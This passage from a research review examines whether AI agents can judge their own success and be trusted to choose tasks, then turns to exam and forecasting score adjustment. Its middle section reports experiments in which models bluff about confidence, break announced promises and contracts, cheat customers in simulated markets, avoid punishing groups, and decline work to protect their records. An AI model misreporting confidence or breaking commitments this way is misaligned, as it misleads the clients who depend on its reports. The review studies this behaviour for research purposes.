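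*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) found the same split in older models, which predicted unknown entries in 31 tables of data. The predicted probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, but GPT-4o-mini still had a median AUROC of 0.72. The models' ratings of their own skill at each kind of prediction were a comparatively poor guide to their performance. An agent's claim to be good at refunds in general may therefore be less informative than its estimates for particular requests.

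### Estimates made before starting

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to estimate their chances of completing each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to complete them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

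In the experiment with paid coding contracts, most models were only slightly better at ranking tasks by the ninth contract than at the first, as measured by AUROC, and several smaller models were worse. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more by the end, mainly because they had learned to decline more work.

The experiment may overstate how well models would choose without help. The instructions told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

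It also gives little evidence of whether a model knows its own particular strengths. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore choose perfectly just by recognising tasks that are hard for every model. A client dividing work between two agents needs to know which tasks are hard for one but not the other.

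In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks. They randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that require changes to 107 lines of code on average. Before each attempt, a copy of the same model read the code, without running or changing it, and estimated the chance of success. Another copy estimated it again after reviewing the finished work.

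| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt, when they had less information, but the differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Claude is 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

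Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution misleads the reviewer. Before attempting a task involving a browser's dark mode, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing the finished code, which failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by 11 points for successes and 12 points for failures, and the AUROC did not improve. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates improved calibration much more, cutting the average gap between stated and observed success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding instruction.

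An agent must also act on what it knows. The models in the contract experiment mostly did, but other agents may not. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which adds impossible and ambiguous tasks to two agent benchmarks, warns that an agent may recognise that it can't complete a task and carry on anyway. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examines whether agents know when they need an outside tool, and finds that all the models tested were substantially worse at this on tasks that depended on their own internal abilities.

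### Estimates made during and after the work

If agents can't accurately judge beforehand whether they can complete a task, they could start it and drop it if the work goes badly. This would help only if their estimates of success improved as they worked.

Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software repair tasks, asking ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Only four models were significantly better at the end than after their first step at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The Claude Sonnet models improved early on and then became worse than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail.

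In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, agents' confidence usually fell as they worked. But it fell by similar amounts whether or not they went on to succeed, and average confidence for successes stayed within five points of the average for failures.

Web research gives a different result once the work is finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of a search for answers to difficult questions. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85.

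Li and colleagues think the early estimates are poor because agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. An early estimate may therefore be about a lead that the agent later abandons. The strong result at the end could reflect the type of work, since a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question, while a coding agent usually can't see the tests its work must pass.

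A high AUROC can also come from predicting either which tasks are hard or which attempts at the same task will succeed. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, including repeated attempts at the same tasks. They trained several outside programs to predict the result from the start of a run. After 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), even a neural network had an AUROC of 0.50 when comparing attempts at the same task.

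The results depended strongly on the task. On a scale where 1 means that repeated attempts at a task always end the same way, the four combinations of model and software scored between 0.71 and 0.82. In 216 of 224 comparisons, stopping runs that looked unpromising and starting again had a lower success rate and a higher cost than letting the agent continue.

These findings are fairly encouraging for self-selection. If the task largely determines the result, an agent can in principle make most of its choice before it starts work. Trying each task briefly and keeping only the attempts that go well looks less promising.

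Recent progress has also been uneven. For Princeton's reliability tracker, Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models complete tasks from two benchmarks and then asked how confident they were. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton's summary describes discrimination as stagnating.

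This combination is possible because a model can improve its calibration just by learning how often it succeeds overall. The Princeton figures concern checking finished work, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing tasks. Benchmark errors can also distort them, since an agent that is rightly confident it completed a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

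### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to complete the task. The training rewarded each estimate according to

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated chance, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance.

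Hathidara first used recorded attempts in three simulated environments: household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. Training raised the AUROC in all three, but much of the result could come from the step number. If failed attempts run longer than successful ones, a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. Hathidara therefore also tested a predictor that saw only the step number and the length of the model's output.

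| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, without the effect of step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the simple predictor beat the trained model's stated confidence. But training added some information of its own, because the untrained model's estimates were close to chance (0.48 to 0.53) after the same correction.

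Hathidara then trained the model while it was acting in ALFWorld and looked at its estimates on the first step, before it had received any feedback from the environment and when the step number couldn't help it predict success. The AUROC of these estimates was 0.56 without training and between 0.64 and 0.70 with it, depending on the version of the reward. The model had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, which is what an agent needs to know to choose its tasks, but it still couldn't tell which attempts at the same task would succeed.

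Training was of little practical help in choosing whole tasks, though. The untrained model completed 20% of all tasks, and 36% of the half on which it was most confident over its first three steps. After training, it still completed 35% to 36% of the half selected this way. Training made useful information available at the first step, but a client willing to wait for three steps would have gained nothing from the training.

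The average gap between stated and observed success rates fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Hathidara attributes much of the drop to the model learning that it usually fails. The experiments used a small model in simple environments, so larger agents might respond differently on harder work.

### How much of the allocation gain would survive

In the earlier example, agents A and B complete 12.5 more tasks when the work is divided in the best way than when a coin toss assigns it. Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC of 0.64 roughly indicates how much of that gain an agent could achieve in practice.

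Suppose A takes the tasks it thinks are easy and B gets the rest. A sometimes mistakes an easy task for a hard one, and is equally likely to make the opposite mistake. If A never made either mistake, its AUROC would be 0.865. It would not be 1, because A still fails some easy tasks and completes some hard ones. As mistakes become more common, both the AUROC's distance from 0.5 and the gain over a coin toss shrink in proportion, so

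share of the gain that survives = (AUROC − 0.5) / (0.865 − 0.5)

| AUROC | Gain over a coin toss | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1.0 | 73.5 |
| 0.62 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 4.1 | 76.6 |
| 0.64 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.8 | 77.3 |
| 0.865 (A recognises every easy and hard task) | 12.5 | 85 |

With an AUROC of 0.64, about 38% of the gain remains. The client could get 76 completions by giving every task to B, so asking A to choose adds only about one more. A's choices beat that policy only if its AUROC is above 0.60. The interval around Claude's figure includes both no gain and a gain of 9.6 tasks.

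The calculation also assumes that the client corrects A's overconfidence. If A estimated a 99% chance of success on every task, which was Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate, it might accept them all and complete 69.

An agent's AUROC on one set of tasks is only a rough guide to its AUROC on another, because it depends on the tasks as well as the agent's self-knowledge. Even if B could tell every easy task from every hard one, its AUROC would be only 0.57, since it completes 80% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. A low AUROC can therefore mean that an agent is about equally good at all the tasks.

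### Knowledge that the client lacks

An agent may rank tasks well only because it can tell which ones are hard for everybody. In that case, someone else could produce the same ranking by reading the task descriptions.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built an outside predictor of this kind. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and calculates the chance of success as

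1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The predictor estimates a new task's difficulty from its features. When it used only the problem statement, its AUROC was 0.72 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified.

These figures are not directly comparable with the agents' own forecasts on SWE-bench Pro, though they look better. Ge and colleagues combined the results of many agents, so part of the score comes from telling stronger agents from weaker ones. Using only each agent's average success rate gives an AUROC of 0.66 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but would give 0.5 for a single agent. The predictor also needs results from similar tasks. When the researchers trained it on three other benchmarks, its best AUROC on SWE-bench Pro was 0.70, against 0.57 for average success rates alone.

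*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that fixed features of a task can predict success. However, some of those features come from the correct solution, which a client wouldn't have when assigning the work.

Self-selection has a further problem if each task has a single difficulty for all agents, as in the model that Ge and colleagues used. The most able agent then has the best chance on every task. Agents might still know which tasks to decline, but only differences in cost or capacity would make it worth dividing the work between them. When the researchers fitted this model to all the results on four coding benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95. These figures overstate how well the model would predict new results, because they were measured on the same results used to fit it. But they suggest that coding agents tend to find the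 same tasks hard, and that reversals as large as the one between A and B may be uncommon.

A better test of agents' self-knowledge would use long, unpublished tasks, so that no agent could have trained on the solutions. Each agent would estimate its chances before starting and then attempt every task several times, with no reward for giving a high or low estimate. An outside predictor, trained on earlier results, would make its own estimates from the task descriptions alone. The test would also need current models, because the newest ones in the Princeton experiments are from mid-2026 and the studies of estimates made before an attempt used older ones.

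The experiment on SWE-bench Pro used 100 tasks, which gave a margin of error of about ±0.15 for the AUROC of Claude's predictions before the attempt. Reducing that margin to ±0.05 would take roughly 800 to 900 tasks if the other conditions stayed the same.

If the agents predicted their own results no better than the outsider did, a client could assign work from the descriptions without asking them. If they predicted better, the evaluator could take the tasks that only one of A and B completes, correct for each agent's general overconfidence, and count how often the successful agent had given itself the higher chance of success. The client needs this comparison to know whether letting A and B choose would send tasks to the agent that can complete them.

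## Do agents choose and report honestly when the score pays?

An agent that can tell which tasks it will complete may still have reasons not to say so. If clients hire agents that report high chances of success, an agent can win work by overstating its chances. If one visible failure drives clients away, an agent can protect its record by turning down tasks it would probably complete. In both cases, the client doesn't get the agent's private knowledge, which is what makes self-selection useful.

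### Why honest reports don't last

*The Confidence Game* models the problem as two rounds between a user and an agent. In each round, the user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, then reports high or low confidence. If hired, it collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user sees the agent's result only if she delegates.

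In the paper's experiments, treating its units as dollars, a completed task is worth $1 to the user, her own effort costs 50 cents and the fee is 10 cents. The agent completes an easy task 85% of the time and a hard one 15% of the time. Delegating is better for the user if the chance of success is above

1 − (0.50 − 0.10)/1 = 60%

so she wants to hand over the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. She doesn't know how often the agent gets easy tasks, or whether it is honest. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees over the two rounds.

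Honest reporting by strategic agents can be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, only if the report doesn't affect what the agent earns. Otherwise, a user who believed that these agents told the truth would take every report of high confidence to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

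How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what a failure would cost it. If the user would trust it even after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff earns a fee now but loses the next one 85% of the time. With a weight of δ on the first round and 1 − δ on the second, bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

or when δ is above 0.46. Agents that care more about the second round still bluff on some hard tasks. A better reputation can even make bluffing more common, because the user is readier to blame a failure on bad luck.

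### A language model in the agent's role

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so miscalibration could not explain a false report. The user existed only as a description in the prompt. The researchers varied the user's trust in the agent and the weight on the first round, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

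The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. When the user trusted the agent and the first round had the most weight, the theory predicts that the agent will bluff by reporting high confidence on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72%. One reason is that it underestimated its chances of getting the work. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model predicted that she would do so about 68% of the time.

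The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often the model bluffed. The 56% comes from a prompt that made the model write down its expected payoff from each report before choosing one. Under four other prompts, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

Bluffing on this scale makes the reports much less useful. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. With an honest agent, the user delegates the 50 easy ones and gains 25 cents on each, or $12.50 in total. An agent that reports at the measured rates claims high confidence on 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. It completes just under 60% of these 77 tasks, so delegating them is no better for the user than doing them herself. Knowing how often the agent bluffs doesn't help her, because she still can't tell which of the 77 are hard.

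Averaged over all situations in the experiment, a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% is lost information, which she couldn't recover even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs. The researchers measured only first-round reports, so these figures also rely on the assumption that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round.

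### Confidence on real questions

The researchers also tested the model on multiple-choice maths questions without telling it its chance of success. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
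| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers among those stated with at least 90% confidence | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence doubled, but about two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The model's confidence also became much less informative, which is a clearer sign of strategic reporting. In the game, it claimed complete certainty in 56% of its reports. On questions where it had stated a chance below 60% outside the game, it claimed at least 60% in the game about two thirds of the time.

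This is worse for a client that lets agents choose their tasks than a uniform exaggeration would be, because the client could correct a uniform exaggeration using past results. The exercise covers only one model and one kind of question, and an agent doing longer work might behave differently.

### Hiding weakness by being turned down

An agent can hide a weakness without lying, because an honest report of low confidence also gets it turned down before it can fail.

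The same incentive can lead an agent to refuse useful work. Suppose it earns a fee f for each task it accepts, a failure costs it future business worth V, and a refusal costs it nothing. It accepts a task with a chance of success p only if

f > (1 − p) × V

Let V be four times the fee. Agent B from the earlier example completes 80% of easy tasks, so its expected loss of future business from accepting one is 0.8 fees. That is less than the fee it earns, so B accepts. It completes 70% of hard tasks, where the expected loss is 1.2 fees, so it declines them. Agent A declines them too. The client sees two agents that do only easy work and can't tell that B is much better at hard tasks. An agent has reason to decline more tasks as its future business becomes more valuable.

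Economists have described this motive in human experts. *The Confidence Game* cites a 2015 model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert advises against action because the audience learns less about the expert when no one acts.

There is little evidence yet that language models strategically under-report their confidence on easy tasks. In theory, a strategic agent does this only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be dishonest than honest. Otherwise, the user has no reason to prefer a low report, because honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks. In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b under-reported its confidence on only 33 of about 2,000 easy tasks. In 31 of those cases, it did so because it expected to earn more in the next round, which fits the strategic motive, but the researchers consider the sample uninformative. The model also had little reason to under-report, because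 the game had only one later round in which it could benefit.

### Breaking announced promises

Random enforcement depends on whether agents do what they have promised. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. In one game, diners who split the bill equally each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. Each model read in its prompt what it and the other players had announced, then gave its real choice. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty.

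The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These figures should be read with care because the researchers assigned the models' announcements, using every possible combination, including many bad plans. In another game, for example, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. A model assigned an announcement that it will join an overcrowded bar can stay at home without hurting anyone. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time. When it could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time, which is closer to the behaviour that should worry a client.

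In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. It then saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them.

In groups that used a single model, how often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. This suggests that they were not simply changing their minds after hearing from the others. But the planning prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested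 that the two could differ. A written plan may also not reflect what led to the choice.

Some broken announcements did no harm. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

Agents could also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the restaurant game together, they at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. An agent under random enforcement could likewise improve its record by promising less.

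### From games to task commitments

In the games, a player can always carry out the action it announced, so they measure only its willingness to keep a promise. Keeping a commitment to a task also requires ability. An agent may try to settle a refund request and fail, or it may have lacked the means from the start, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines.

The reasons for breaking a promise also differ. A player announces an action partly to influence the others, and can gain when they respond. An agent that breaks a promise to finish a client's task gains mainly by saving effort. The games show that models will depart from a stated intention when they benefit, but the 56.6% figure does not estimate how often agents would drop promised work.

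Contracts are a closer match. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents acted as suppliers and customers. They kept breaking contracts even as the chance that the terms could be met rose from 55% to 95%, so difficulty was not the main cause. One supplier, run by Claude Opus 5, deliberately broke its contract once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. A preliminary analysis, which relied partly on a language model, classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6% of suppliers', which is the more relevant figure for agents that promise to do work.

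### Incentives in the prompt and missing penalties

Defenders of self-selection can reply that the prompts encouraged this behaviour. *The Confidence Game* told the model that it was strategic and that its report did not have to match the truth. Shi and colleagues told models to maximise their outcome. Neither experiment imposed a direct penalty for a false report or a broken promise.

But agents don't seem to need an instruction to be selfish in order to cheat. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 agents sold services to customers who couldn't tell which service they needed. In unregulated one-round markets, sellers with no stated objective always planned to provide the cheap service and charge the high price, as did sellers told to maximise their own payoff. Telling sellers to care about fairness or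 the joint payoff removed most of this cheating. The prompts still asked every agent to find a strategy for the game, so the results don't show how an agent would behave in ordinary use.

Reputation was a weak substitute for penalties. Over 16 rounds in the unregulated market, letting customers recognise sellers lowered the rate at which default sellers planned to under-serve them by only about six percentage points. Customers kept buying when prices were low, even from sellers that had cheated them. Under a liability rule, sellers stopped under-serving customers only because they no longer could, and they still overcharged.

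Audits can change what models report if the models understand the consequences. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, models overwhelmingly withheld information if the audit depended on what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth if it didn't. When models saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. An advantage of a lottery over sealed commitments is that the agent's wording can't influence the draw, but an agent may not work out what this means for its earnings.

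Training could teach agents to respond to audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested fines during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. With the average fine held constant, frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The trained model's win rate, as scored by a judge, rose about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. The deterrence threshold for random enforcement depends only on the chance of a check times the penalty, so it would not predict this difference. This may be because a few heavily fined samples can dominate a training update. That explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that only reads about the penalty before starting work.

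Agents that can choose where to work may also avoid enforcement. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other group and cooperated.

None of these experiments lets an agent pick real tasks, promise to complete them and then face a random check. A direct test could first run an agent several times on a few hundred tasks, with nothing at stake, to estimate its chance of completing each one. Fresh copies would then commit to tasks in exchange for a credit and work under a limited computing budget, so that skipping a promised task would save computation. After the deadline, a lottery would decide which commitments carried a penalty if unmet. The researchers would grade the other commitments too, without consequences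 for the agent.

Researchers would randomly vary the chance of a check and the size of the penalty, with one group facing no penalty. They would give some copies of the agents ordinary instructions and tell others to maximise their earnings. The main result would be how often agents broke promises on tasks they could normally complete. If agents broke half of these promises without a penalty, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 385 such promises per group, and more if an agent's failures tended to occur together. Comparing a 10% chance of a $20 penalty with a 50% chance of a $4 penalty would show whether frequent checks matter in themselves, since the expected penalty is $2 in both cases.

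The researchers could also make agents attempt randomly drawn tasks, including ones they had declined, to look for hidden ability or weakness. If an agent completed many declined tasks that it would have gained from promising to do, it was either underrating itself or protecting its record. Estimates it had given when nothing was at stake would help distinguish between these explanations.

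## Can scores on self-chosen tasks be compared?

Even honest agents can have records that are hard to compare, because each has attempted different tasks. The same problem arises in exams that let students choose which questions to answer, and in forecasting contests, where few people have time to forecast every event. Statisticians in both fields try to correct scores for the difficulty of the questions each person answered. This correction works best when chance or timing determines who answers what, and is much less dependable when people pick the questions that suit them.

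### The missing results

Suppose agent A from the earlier example takes only easy tasks and completes 95% of them. Agent B takes both kinds and completes 80% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. To compare the two records, the evaluator has to know how A would have done on the hard tasks.

The usual method estimates this from other agents' results. Ge and colleagues' formula, which education researchers call the Rasch model, gives each task a single difficulty for all agents. Moving from an easy task to a hard one therefore multiplies every agent's odds of success by the same number. B's odds are 4 to 1 on easy tasks and 7 to 3 on hard ones, so the multiplier is 0.58. A's odds on easy tasks are 19 to 1, so the model predicts odds of about 11 to 1 on hard ones, or a 92% chance of success, when A's true chance is 30%. The adjustment would put A's reliability over the whole pool at 94%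 instead of 69%, wrongly ranking A above B, whose reliability is 76%.

Nothing in A's record could reveal this error, because A has no results on hard tasks. Adding more agents wouldn't help if every agent that is weak on hard tasks avoids them. The error would probably be smaller for coding work, where Ge and colleagues' results suggest that agents tend to struggle with the same tasks.

Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, describe two conditions under which the Rasch model gives valid results when students choose their questions. Bradlow and Thomas derived them in 1998:

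- Students can't tell which questions they would answer correctly.
- Stronger and weaker students don't differ in how often they pick easy or hard questions.

Bradlow and Thomas also simulated what happens when these conditions fail. Each of 5,000 simulated students answered 50 compulsory questions and chose one question from each of 75 pairs. When students could tell which questions they would get right, the model underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the optional ones. When stronger and weaker students chose differently, the model overestimated the difficulty of hard questions and underestimated that of easy ones. Bradlow and Thomas noted that very little was known about how badly real students violate the conditions.

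The main argument for self-selection is that agents can tell which tasks they will complete. If they can, the first condition fails and the adjustment is invalid.

### Students who chose and then answered everything

An experimenter can find the missing results by asking students which questions they would prefer to answer and then having them answer them all. Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993) did this in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, using multiple-choice questions and 213 high school students who took the Advanced Placement exam in chemistry. (Pena and colleagues give the number of students as 225.)

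Pena and colleagues report results for one pair of questions, items 11 and 12. Item 12 was much harder, and only 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on item 11, so most of them would have gained by choosing it instead. The students who preferred item 11 did better on both questions than those who preferred item 12.

The choices therefore depended on ability, which violates the conditions for a fair adjustment. An examiner who saw only the chosen answers would judge item 12 by a weaker group's results and think it even harder than it was. Extra credit based on that estimate would be too generous to the students who chose that item.

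Wang and colleagues conclude that an exam can allow choice fairly only when the choice is unnecessary. If students' choices are unrelated to how well they would have done, an examiner can adjust for difficulty, but the students gain nothing by choosing. If the two are related, the examiner lacks the results needed to adjust.

Liu and Wang (2015), in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, repeated the experiment with 513 students aged about 14 and seven pairs of maths questions, and also found a link between students' choices and their ability that was too strong to ignore. In a study of 618 students in Hawaii, Wang (1999) notes that test takers often score lower on the more popular questions. A question's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is, although the lower scores don't show that most students choose badly, since the popular questions may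 attract weaker students.

In their review *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) accept that examiners can build choice into a test if they also collect answers from fully motivated students who did not select their own questions. They are more pessimistic about portfolios, in which students submit work of their own choosing. There can be as many different portfolios as students, and no statistical method can then put the scores on a common scale. An agent's record in an open marketplace resembles a portfolio more than an exam with a few optional questions, because each agent may have done a different set of jobs.

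### What the choices themselves reveal

If strong and weak students choose differently, an examiner can also learn something about a student from the choice alone. In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) scored students only on which questions they picked. They found that this score may be as reliable as one from traditional grading, and students don't have to answer the questions. They recommend that students record their choices before they start.

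In *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, Culpepper and Balamuta (2015) reached a similar result with a design in which everyone answered two questions and then chose one, so no results were missing. The payment rule encouraged people to choose questions suited to their ability, and their choices were about as informative as their answers.

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added forecasters' choices of questions to a statistical model of their forecasts. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and including these choices gave better estimates of ability than the forecasts alone.

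The earlier example shows when this would work for agents. If the agents share the client's gains and losses, only B accepts the hard tasks, so the client could correctly guess from the two lists alone that B is more reliable over the whole pool. But if clients rank agents by selective success rate, the lists are identical.

Scoring agents directly on which tasks they choose would also change their choices. If a marketplace gave agents credit for accepting hard tasks, A could accept them too, and its choices would no longer show that it is weaker. Thissen and Wainer's method has this problem whenever the people being scored know how it works and nobody checks whether they can do the tasks they chose.

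Researchers can also use students' choices to improve the adjustment for difficulty. Pena and colleagues estimate how hard each question is partly from which questions students tend to choose together. They simulated 1,000 students who each chose 20 of 50 questions. When the choices weren't random, their method estimated difficulty much better than the standard Rasch model. Liu and Wang added a second hidden trait to the model, a student's tendency to choose in a certain way. When they hid the answers to questions that students had not chosen, this model came closer than standard ones to the estimates from the full set of answers.

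These methods still rely on assumptions about why people choose. The simulated students chose questions based on their ability and the questions' difficulty, but an agent might choose a task for its fee. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, a study of skipped questions, also warns that models that treat the tendency to skip as a hidden trait aren't always less biased than marking skipped questions wrong.

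### How forecasting benchmarks adjust for difficulty

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on estimating the chances of future events. It uses about 500 new questions every two weeks, so a model released this year answers different questions from one released last year.

The benchmark starts from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment for each question as

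adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench measures question difficulty in two ways. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. For questions generated from databases, a statistical model uses all the forecasts together to estimate one number for each forecaster's ability and one for each question's difficulty.

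Suppose a market gave one event a 90% chance and another a 60% chance, and both happened. The market's Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.16. A model that gave the same probabilities would get the same raw scores as the market, but its adjusted score would be equal on both questions, so it would gain nothing by answering only the easier one.

In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced the adjusted score on its leaderboard with an index, calculated as

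100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

with negative averages counted as zero. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. This makes the results easier to read but doesn't change the adjustment for difficulty.

An adjusted comparison is less certain when forecasters have few questions in common. In results from 2025, GPT-4.5 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. But GPT-4.5 had answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison relies entirely on other models that link the two sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in how they compare with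 AI.

The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters arose from timing, which is easier to correct for than deliberate choice. Suppose a forecaster beats the market by 0.05 on football questions and trails it by 0.05 on politics questions. If the forecaster answers only football questions, its adjusted score is 0.05 better than the market's, although an even mix would show no advantage. The adjustment corrects for difficulty that all forecasters face, but not for a forecaster's particular strengths.

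Another method compares each system with the others that answered the same question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score for each question from each system's own score, so a negative result means the system did better than average. This is reasonable if the same mix of systems answers every question. In the agent example, however, if only A took easy tasks and only B took hard ones, each agent would be compared with itself, and both would score zero.

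Merkle and colleagues had to deal with self-selection more directly in an earlier paper, *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, which used data from a forecasting tournament where 1,593 people could choose among 199 questions. Their method can compare people who answered no questions in common, but it assumes that the missing forecasts can be ignored. They thought this was unlikely to be true for the full data, so they kept only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. This avoided most of the missing data, but those frequent forecasters undoubtedly differed from the rest.

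### The best result from a larger batch

An evaluator who can't correct a score on self-chosen tasks might still learn a lot from it by taking the selection into account. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) asks whether the best results picked from a larger batch are more or less informative than the same number of results picked at random. One of its applications is an exam in which students choose their questions.

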